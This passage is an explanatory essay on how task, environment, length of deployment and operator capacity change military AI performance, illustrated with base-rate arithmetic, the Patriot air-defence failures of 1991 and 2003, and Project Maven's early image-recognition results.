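# How task, environment, length of deployment and operator capacity change the performance of military AI systems

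## How task, environment, time and operators affect a military AI system

Military artificial intelligence is software that does part of the work of finding, judging or attacking things in war, or of planning how to. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) counts among its early forms the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s, which ran on rules that engineers wrote by hand. Most newer systems rely on machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from large numbers of examples. Some of this software steers weapons, and some supports decisions. A decision-support system analyses data and gives people information, predictions or recommendations, while a person formally decides. The distinction matters for regulation because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, even ones that recommend targets (Rosen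 and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support Systems*).

The same software in a military AI system does better or worse depending on the task, environment, length of deployment and operator capacity, so no single figure gives the system's accuracy.

The task is the job the system has to do. A program that reliably picks out tanks in a photograph may be useless for predicting which of those tanks will attack tomorrow.

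The environment is everything around the system that affects what it senses and what its output means. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) lists terrain, weather, civilian populations and the enemy. A camera system that follows a truck across open desert can lose it among trees, and an enemy who notices this will use trees for cover.

Length of deployment means three things that people often confuse. The first is how many hours the system has run since its last restart. A small timing error in a radar's computer can grow with each of those hours. The second is how out of date the model or its data is. Image software trained on last summer's photographs, for example, may have to identify vehicles in this winter's camouflage. The third is how long the crews have been on campaign. They check a machine's output less well in the sixth week of night shifts than in the first. A restart may fix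 the timing error, but it won't update old data, and neither a restart nor new data will help a tired crew.

Operator capacity is the time, attention, training, information and authority that a person has to check or overrule the system's output. An officer with two minutes, two camera feeds and the authority to reject the output can catch a mistake that the same officer would let through with ten seconds and one feed.

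### The model and the system around it

Developers usually test a model on examples kept out of its training and count the right answers. The score describes the model's performance on those examples. In service, the model is one part of a larger system that also includes the data that reach it, the crew that reads its output and the procedure that determines what happens next. That system can perform much worse than the model did in testing, or better if the crew has a good way to catch the model's errors.

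A system can also score well for the wrong reason. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) retells a well-known case in which an image classifier that seemed to tell huskies from wolves was responding to snow in the background. Its score would stay high on photographs with the same pattern of snow but fall sharply once that pattern changed, and the original test would not have revealed the problem.

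### From finding a target to striking it

Armies describe targeting as a cycle. The version Pfaff uses has four steps: decide, detect, deliver and assess. Air forces divide the middle of the process into more steps, and the stages that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe for the US joint air tasking cycle fit inside it.

First, commanders and their staffs decide what kinds of target matter to the operation and where to point their sensors. Image-recognition software then detects vehicles or buildings in pictures from drones and satellites, and other programs connect those detections with radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports. The system may then produce a nomination, which is a proposal to consider a person, object or place as a target. Staff must then develop the target by gathering evidence about what it is and who is near it, and somebody must judge whether an attack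 would be lawful.

If the target passes that review, planners choose a weapon and a way of using it (weaponeering) and assign an aircraft or a battery to the job (allocation). At this stage, software can suggest which weapon to use on which target, model the weapon's effects and estimate the harm to civilians. In the delivery step, it can also write the orders in the right format and send them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) also describes last-mile targeting, in which software on board a weapon completes the final approach, for instance after the link to its operator fails. Assessment follows the strike and covers whether the weapon hit, whether it worked and what should change in the next round.

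How long these steps take depends on the target. Staff select and review a deliberate target in advance, and the US air tasking cycle allows 72 hours of planning. A dynamic target turns up during operations, and staff have to fit the steps into whatever time it leaves. Arthur Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites estimates that AI could cut the time for target search, recognition and analysis from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds.

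Holland Michel also sees a danger in merging the steps. A person once took part in each step, but one system may now run several of them and produce a finished proposal that a human can only approve or refuse. An early mistake then affects every later calculation. If the software labels a bus as a troop carrier, for example, the estimate of civilian harm comes out low because the calculation includes no civilians on board.

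### What the measurements mean

Recall is the share of real targets that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections or nominations that are correct. A detector that flags every object in sight has perfect recall but very low precision. Most detectors give each object a confidence score and flag those above some threshold, so a crew that lowers the threshold will generally find more targets but also get more false alarms.

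Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of observed objects or people that are targets. For example, a detector that finds 90% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else might observe 10,000 objects in each of two places. Half the objects are targets in the first place, which could be a stretch of front line that civilians have left. In the second, which could be a town, 1% of the objects are targets.

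| | Half are targets | 1 in 100 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 5,000 | 100 |
| Other objects present | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Correct flags (90% of targets) | 4,500 | 90 |
| False flags (5% of other objects) | 250 | 495 |
| All flags | 4,750 | 585 |
| Precision | 4,500 ÷ 4,750 = about 95% | 90 ÷ 585 = about 15% |

The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

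The detector has the same code, recall and false-alarm rate in both places. But about 19 in 20 of its flags are right on the front line, and fewer than 1 in 6 are right in the town. To raise precision in the town to 95%, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, from 5% to about 0.05%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all objects that the detector sorts correctly, does not show this. It is 92.5% on the front line and about 95% in the town, because nearly all objects in the town are non-targets, which the detector sorts correctly more often than targets. A detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate there.

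A specification that fixes only the detection rate and the false-alarm rate leaves out the number a commander most needs. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes reliability in roughly those two terms, as high detection probabilities and adequate false-alarm rates, but adds "in defined use cases". That qualification is important because a false-alarm rate that is adequate for the front line is far too high for a town.

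The same arithmetic shows why the model's precision need not be the system's. Suppose that the crew in the town checks all 585 flags against a second source, keeps every real target and throws out nine in ten of the false ones. About 50 false flags remain beside the 90 real targets, and precision after review is around 64%. A crew that approves everything leaves it at 15%. (The nine in ten is an assumption for the sake of the example.)

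Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system puts 85% confidence on each of 100 vehicles being enemy tanks, about 85 of them are. Calibration also tends to get worse when a system moves to a new environment. If engineers set the detector's confidence scores on front-line data, it might assign 95% confidence to a group of flags there, and about 95% of them would be right. In the town, 15% of the flags with that same score would be right.

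A detector's recall and false-alarm rate usually change when it is moved to a new setting, although everything so far has assumed that they stay the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with overhead pictures of Houston, Russia and Germany. Software that learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily work in the other two places, where the landscape looks different. This example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no measured loss of performance. It also gives a real example, in which models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. The paper adds that operators can see performance fall in some cases but not in others.

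Drift is a loss of performance over time caused by changes in the world, the enemy, the data or the system's internal state. It differs from distribution shift, which can reduce a model's performance on its first day in a new country. Drift happens faster in war because the enemy is trying to cause it. The ICRC, in its comments on Holland Michel's report, warns that adversaries will behave in deliberately deceptive ways "that quickly render training data obsolete".

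Operators can be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should lead them to question it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Cummings, describes the bias as much stronger under high cognitive load, time pressure and high stakes, which a targeting cell can face all at once.

### Why the factors interact

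A change in task, environment, length of deployment or operator capacity alters the other factors. No factor therefore lowers performance by a fixed amount, and an evaluator cannot measure the four losses separately and add them up.

If smoke and rubble in the example town double the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% and recall stays the same, the detector produces 990 false flags alongside its 90 correct ones, and precision drops to about 8%. The environment also affects the crew indirectly, because they now have 1,080 flags to review instead of 585. With no extra people, they must either let flags wait or spend about half as long on each. The review that raised precision to 64% depended on careful checking, so it becomes less effective just as the detector's output gets worse.

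*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a hypothetical command system that keeps reassigning tasks as units change status. The number of items each officer has to monitor depends on how fast the system produces them, not on the size of the staff, so officers have the least time to intervene when operations move fastest. The paper also notes that approval rates rise both when a system improves and when operators start approving out of habit. A 98% approval rate could therefore mean that the system is excellent or that operators have stopped checking its output. Only a record of what operators reject, and why, can begin to show which is true.

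If a crew is overloaded for a week, the model's performance can suffer for longer than that. A crew that can barely keep up has no time to record the model's mistakes, and developers who never hear about those mistakes cannot correct for drift. Pfaff makes the general point that a system's picture of the world grows less accurate without working feedback.

However, Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching a machine that is nearly always right and their own skills decay. By this argument, a system that fails more often is typically safer because its operators stay alert. The first claim is plausible, but the second seems too strong for targeting, where a detector that fails often also overwhelms its crew with false alarms, as in the smoke-filled town. Operators can fail from boredom or overload,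 and which is the greater risk depends on the task, the environment and the length of deployment.

### Two ways to judge a system in context

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), presents a framework for commanders who must decide whether to use an AI decision-support system. The framework groups its questions under scope, data and human-machine interaction.

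Scope is about whether anyone has defined what the system is for. Problems of scope include the failure of models in unfamiliar settings and the greater difficulty of predicting people than physical events. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the physics is known. Weather forecasts are reliable only a week or so ahead, even with good physics and enormous amounts of data, and no physical laws predict what an enemy commander will do next. Chatbots that seem able to do any job are another concern, because operators will use them for tasks on which nobody has tested them.

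Under data, they ask whether the training data justify the system's conclusions and how often someone updates the data. Military data are often scarce, because wars are rare and enemies hide what matters most. They are also often skewed, for example when one busy sensor supplies too much of the data and everybody comes to rely on it. Under human-machine interaction, they ask what the person and the machine can do together "as a single system within a given context". This category includes automation bias and organisations' habit of treating a faster tool as a reason to cut staff.

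Their first recommendation is that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a system, and change its settings as conditions change. As a precedent, they cite the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun that can fire without a human command. Crews switch on that mode only under strict conditions. The framework's questions cover all four factors, though they address time mainly through the age of the data. The framework leaves the threshold to the commander, so an officer who learns that the landscape differs from the training data still has to judge how much difference is acceptable.

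In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that commanders should ask whether the whole arrangement of people, models, data and procedures fits the situation well enough to understand it and adapt. Pfaff considers whether a model is reliable in isolation to be often the wrong question.

His argument starts from a distinction, borrowed from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which may have none, or none that anyone can recognize. Whether a vehicle is a tank is a puzzle. People can in principle check the machine's answer and retrain it when it is wrong, so its past reliability is informative. What the enemy intends and which plan is best are mysteries. A plan that fails may still have been the best one available, and a plan that succeeds may have rested on a coincidence in the data, so a success rate is much less informative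 for such outputs.

He proposes assessing three kinds of fit instead of reliability alone. Representational fit is whether the system shows the relevant facts accurately and in a usable form. Inferential fit is whether people and machine together produce plausible explanations that are consistent with the rest of what they know. Output and adaptive fit is whether good and timely decisions follow, and whether feedback improves later ones. Staffs would check all three in every decision cycle and watch for decline.

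The base-rate example supports a good part of this. A detector with fixed recall and a fixed false-alarm rate was useful in one place and mostly wrong in another, and studying the detector alone would not have shown where it would be useful. Reliability figures are still necessary. Pfaff includes precision and recall among his measures of representational fit, and nobody could have calculated the 15% without them. Commanders need those figures for each set of conditions, plus some account of what the crew does with the output.

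Measuring the rest is a harder problem. Pfaff proposes measures but gives no trial results. He concedes that one of them, how well a hypothesis guides action, may be subjective, because it depends on how much risk the commander will accept. He also grants that a decision's quality can be fully assessed only after the decision is carried out. He compares his standard to that of predators, which survive without catching everything they chase. The comparison works for missed opportunities but works badly for strikes on the wrong target, because the error harms someone other than the attacker and even good feedback comes too late to help them.

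## The Patriot air-defence system in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot is a mobile American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. Its automation in 1991 and 2003 was rule-based and used no machine learning. The system's record still matters for newer systems because official investigators studied its failures closely and, in one case, measured how quickly performance fell.

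A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station, a communications group and eight launchers. About six batteries form a battalion, and a command centre coordinates them. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

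### Dhahran, 1991: the clock error

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit that protected the nearby air base, did not fire at the missile. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, investigated, and its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

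Patriot's radar first searched a wide area of sky. When it detected something with the characteristics of a Scud missile, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate where it should appear next. The radar then processed only signals from that small area, called the range gate. If the radar detected the object inside the gate, this confirmed that it was a Scud, and the system could engage it. If the gate was in the wrong place, the system lost the target.

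The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on. To get seconds, it multiplied the count by 0.1. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal: the digits run 0.000110011001100... without end. The computer's registers (its short-term storage slots) held only 24 bits, so it dropped everything after the 23rd binary place. The stored value was too small by about one part in a million, or more exactly:

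stored value = 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

The clock therefore lost slightly less than a ten-millionth of a second with each tick. Over 100 hours it ticked 3.6 million times, and the losses added up to 0.34 seconds.

This alone would not have moved the gate very far. The computer needed the time between two radar detections, and if both clock readings are 0.34 seconds slow, the interval between them is still almost exactly right. Skeel explains the larger shift in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992). Programmers had modified the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one change converted clock time more accurately. The program needed the conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert the new version in all of them. The computer could then subtract a slow reading produced by the old conversion from an accurate one produced by the new conversion.

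Suppose two detections come one second apart after the system has run for 100 hours. The old conversion puts the first at 359,999.6567 seconds, and the new one puts the second at 360,001. The computer therefore calculates an interval of 1.3433 seconds instead of 1, and looks for the Scud about a third of a second's travel ahead of its true position.

GAO calculated the error for different running times. It also found that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours and that the shift grew in proportion to time. The last column applies these two findings to every row.

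| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

According to the Army's Patriot Project Office, the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which would happen after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100. (The distances in the table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. GAO elsewhere gives 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. The target is far outside the gate either way.)

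The Army was slightly less certain about the cause than GAO. Its investigators concluded that the software fault was the most likely cause but that nobody would ever know for sure, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). GAO later checked the Army's explanation against the machine instructions, so the mechanism is well established. It is less clear whether an accurate clock would have saved the barracks. It would have let the battery track the Scud and fire, but Skeel mentions serious doubts about how often Patriot missiles hit Scuds.

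### The warning before the attack

Engineers had designed Patriot for a war in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. A battery there would have moved often to avoid detection and operated for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, batteries generally stayed in permanent positions to guard cities, ports and airfields, so they could run for days.

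Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders refused to attach external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and their data gave the first sign of trouble. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Project Office received Israeli data that showed the 20% shift after eight hours.

Army officials confirmed the problem and corrected the software, but they assumed that the Israelis were unusual and that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. GAO found that the officials never used the data to work out when the system would stop tracking targets. If eight hours produce a 20% shift, 20 hours at that rate produce a 50% shift.

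The Army released the new software on 16 February. On 21 February the Project Office told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a correction was on its way. The message did not specify how many hours counted as "very long". Until the correction arrived, crews could have cleared the error by restarting the computer every few hours. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

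According to GAO, the new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because wartime transport took time to arrange. The Seattle Times, drawing on Army documents, reported that the software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February and that Alpha Battery installed it only after the attack. Both dates could be right if the tape took two days to reach Dhahran after entering the country. The newspaper also reported that no alert went to operators, which conflicts with GAO's account of the 21 February message. In both accounts, the crew at Dhahran did not know that 20 hours was the limit.

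### Iraq, 2003: the Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, the task it had failed at in Dhahran. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. In the same campaign, Patriot missiles destroyed two coalition aircraft and killed three aircrew.

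The first aircraft hit was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men on board.

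The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several contributory causes. The Patriot computer classified missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

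Identification also failed. Military aircraft carry a transponder that marks them as friendly by answering a coded radio query (IFF, for "identification friend or foe"). The battery sent the encrypted query, Mode 4, but the Tornado did not answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in the power supply, that the cockpit did not show to the crew. Coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board held that this made the accident more likely, but if the transponder had no power at all, it could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

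The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture. The board thought seeing it would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was coming at them, so waiting would have seemed dangerous.

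US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification simply to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but considered the rules themselves part of the cause because they were too weak to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft. The British explanation is more convincing, because a transponder can always fail and the other safeguards exist for that case.

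### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and judged itself to be the target. The reports reinforced each other, and the command centre ordered a launch.

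Hawley describes the launch differently. After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before any engagement, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. When the suspected ballistic missile appeared, the officer in charge at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

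According to Hawley, there was no missile, and electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track. The interceptor, a newer type with its own seeker, flew to where the missile should have been, found the F/A-18 instead and hit it. If so, the second battery's report was poor confirmation of the first, because similar radars in the same conditions can suffer from the same interference.

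Both accounts report the false identification, but they differ on whether anyone decided to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that Central Command found violations of standard launch procedures but published no details. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents. Hawley's version should therefore be read as the informed view of an insider who studied the case for the Army.

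### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriots engaged enemy ballistic missiles nine times. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile. With about 60 batteries in the field, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

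Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. In the same month, by Hawley's count, two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The error rate per engagement was much higher than the rate per sortie because real targets were so rare, which is an example of the base-rate effect. If Iraq had fired hundreds of missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, less than 1% of its engagements would have been wrong.

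The Board considered Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators who trusted the software, to be designed for heavy missile attacks and "a poor match" for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also found that the Mode 4 identification system had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and said it remained puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". These problems extended beyond Patriot. In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

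### Hawley on crews that mostly watch

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who worked on the reply, was not surprised by the shootdowns. He had warned in a 1992 paper that there would be trouble if the Army relied on automatic mode.

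Hawley traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly objects could confuse it and commanders would accept enormous risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where many objects are hard to identify. Its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews to leave the mode off. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for step-by-step human control, so crews switched it on in 1991. Hawley says the Army came out of the Gulf War overconfident in the mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

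Automatic mode also changes the operator's job. A person who guides each engagement stays familiar with the situation, whereas a person who supervises a machine can go for days with nothing to do. That person has to notice the rare error, understand it and step in within a minute or so. Hawley thinks that people are very bad at this and, like Zerilli and colleagues, that long periods without a fault make them worse. (Experiments on attention and workload test the point more directly.)

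Hawley argues that a more automated system needs more skilled operators, not less skilled ones as many people assume, because they have to know how the software reaches its conclusions to see when it has gone wrong. After 1991 the Army instead cut training and put less experienced people into crews. The remaining training taught what the Army's own board of inquiry called "rote drills", and crews qualified by carrying out procedures correctly. A crew trained this way can handle any situation in the drill, but in an unfamiliar one it will tend to approve whatever the machine proposes. Hawley calls the result "a de facto fully automated system".

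The British inquiry had criticised the same habit of trusting the system, and the Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* notes that the Board's report reinforced the laboratory's recommendations.

The sharpest disagreement was over who was to blame for the loss of the F/A-18. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, arguing that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

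Hawley is also less hopeful than the Board about the remedy, because he thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. His account of the F/A-18 case supports this view. Keeping launchers on standby added a human step, and the officer triggered the launch while carrying out that step. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. He would still keep automatic operation, because a crew that had to approve every shot could not keep up with a mass attack.

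Hawley had warned the Army for years without success, and *Patriot Wars* is openly a personal account. But his claims about training are well supported, because the British board separately reached similar conclusions. He says such research can predict the kinds of error that will happen, but not when or how often. By 2017, he wrote, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and taught crews to question its classifications, but it had not made training much longer. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

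In his view, part of the trouble begins during development, because the Army fixes its requirements early and tests the whole system late, when little time or money is left to redesign the operator's role. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise uses the 2003 shootdowns as evidence that flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents.

### What each factor contributed

Running time was the decisive factor at Dhahran. The same battery with the same software could have tracked the same Scud a few minutes after a restart. But running time mattered this much only because the task and the environment had also changed. The new task involved faster targets and led to an incomplete software change that stopped the clock errors from cancelling out. For a target moving at twice the speed of sound, the 0.34-second error would have shifted the gate by about 230 metres instead of 687.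 In the new environment, the battery stayed in one place, so nothing forced the crew to switch it off.

None of the investigations into the 2003 incidents named running time as a cause. A short deployment was part of the problem for the battery that shot down the Tornado, because its crew were already on duty while their communications equipment was in transit. The environment mattered most in that campaign. There were thousands of friendly aircraft and few missiles, identification signals often failed and, if Hawley is right, there was enough radar interference to make the system detect a missile that did not exist. The task also contributed, because the classification rules were written to cover every anti-radiation missile in the world.

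The British board believed that a working transponder would have saved the Tornado, and that a delay in firing probably would have too.

In 2003 the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but they had only a minute to decide, had a poor view of the airspace and had been trained to trust the screen. The crew in 1991 had days in which to do a 90-second restart but did not know that they needed one. The Seattle Times reported that other crews usually switched their computers off after several hours, which cleared the error without their knowing about it. On the night of the attack Major Larry Hollars, who commanded the battalion, could see on his monitor that Alpha Battery's radar was not tracking the Scud. By then it was too late for a restart, which took at least a minute, because the missile was about 20 miles from the air base, or roughly 20 seconds away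 at the speed GAO gives.

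## Project Maven's image recognition outside its training conditions

Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, began in April 2017 with the narrow task of finding objects in drone video. Its software learned its classification rules from examples, so its performance depended on how closely a new place resembled the places in those examples. By contrast, engineers had written Patriot's rules by hand, so the British investigators could examine them and conclude that they were too broad.

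The Pentagon wanted the software because its drones filmed far more than people could watch. US Central Command's video for 2017 alone could amount to 700,000 hours, or 80 years, according to an estimate cited in a Modern War Institute essay by Richard Shultz of Tufts University and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command. Analysts counted cars and people on a screen and typed the totals into spreadsheets, according to Gregory Allen (2017) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A team working around the clock could watch only a fraction of one drone's output. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a task where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster, and counting cars seemed to meet both conditions.

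### Training on labelled video

A detector of this kind learns from images in which people have marked and named the objects. The software repeatedly predicts what an image contains, compares its prediction with the label and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. Maven's staff labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets and hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. Allen explains that they needed so many because operating conditions vary so much. The same truck looks different from another altitude or angle, at another resolution or in a crowd of other vehicles.

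The software drew a box around each object in the video, gave it a class such as person, vehicle or type of building, and followed it from frame to frame. A Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then worked out the object's position on a map. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes this arrangement on the ScanEagle, a small drone, with the larger Predator and Reaper due to follow. None of the classes distinguished a fighter from a farmer. The early models had difficulty even telling men, women and children apart, according to Shultz and Clarke.

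### The first deployments

Maven's models were deployed to a war zone in December 2017. Government Executive reported that they identified objects correctly about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and several software updates.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, attributed the poor start to the change of location. The team had trained the models on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but he said a deployed model is "flying against a different environment than it was trained on". A new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that did not appear in the earlier videos. He thought the software still worked but most needed refinement during its first five days in a real location. The team updated it six times in about eight days.

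Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, explained the procedure in C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018). If the software took a palm tree for a person, the analyst pressed a button marked "train AI", which saved the frames just before and after the mistake. Staff sent those frames out of the war zone for relabelling, developers retrained the model on them, and the new version went back to the analysts, sometimes within a day. (Floyd remembered six rounds in five days, a little faster than Shanahan's account.)

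Unlike the Patriot battery at Dhahran, which got worse with every hour it ran, Maven got better over its first week because people kept correcting it. Analysts had to notice and report mistakes while doing their ordinary jobs, and other people, including airmen waiting for their security clearances, had to relabel the frames. The corrections also fitted the model to one location. Floyd expected to need different models for different regions, and a unit that took the refined model somewhere new could see its performance fall back to near the lower figure.

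It is unclear how much the first location differed from the settings in the training data. Government Executive put the trials at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. Floyd said the first algorithm went to Africa Command, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018) reported that it had been in use there since December. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) places the first use in Somalia, according to Kraus's review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026). *Maven's dawn* (2026), Namir Shabibi's investigation for the casualty monitor Airwars, reports that the models first learned from footage of Somalia. If so, the change of setting in Somalia was smaller than Shanahan's explanation suggests.

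Later accounts of the early models are much less favourable than Government Executive's. Special operations units told Maven's staff that they saw the software's potential but were blunt about its mistakes. Kraus writes that operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it with a contractor's help, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human observer had seen. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarises a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, repeats the lowest figures from Manson's book.

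| Account | Conditions | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Government Executive | A few days into the first trials | About 60% correct |
| Government Executive | Just over a week in, after several updates | About 80% correct |
| Modern War Institute | Early use by special operations units | About 50% of detections accurate |
| Kraus, on Manson's book | Early use, after operators began to find the software helpful | More than half of detections wrong |
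| Bot Mutiny, on Manson's book | First models, in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% |

These figures may all be true, because they probably measure different things in different places. Suppose a video shows 100 people, and the software puts boxes around 80 of them and around 120 bushes and animals. It has found 80% of the people (its recall), but only 40% of its detections are correct (its precision). An official could accurately report the first number and an operator the second. Kraus's figure measures precision, and Shultz and Clarke's seems to as well. The reported 60% and 80% could refer to precision, recall or the share of boxed objects that were labeled correctly.

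The 80% figure is the weakest basis for predicting how Maven would perform elsewhere. It came from one site, after the system had been corrected several times for that site, and the team that reported it had an early success to announce. Shultz and Clarke's 50% figure deserves more weight. Clarke's command was Maven's partner, and their essay is enthusiastic about the project, so they had little reason to understate its performance.

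They also describe on-site retraining as harder than Floyd made it sound. Maven's representatives tried to retrain models at remote bases and ran into technical problems connecting the models to older military systems. The larger obstacle was moving data. Engineers posted hard drives to units in the field, which filled them with video and sent them to Tampa, Florida. Staff there copied the video, selected footage, moved it to another platform for labelling and put it back on portable drives for the developers. Fifty or more drives could be in circulation at once. Floyd's one-day cycle may have worked for a few corrected frames, but a model that needed a lot of new footage had to wait for the drives to arrive.

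### The figures from 2024

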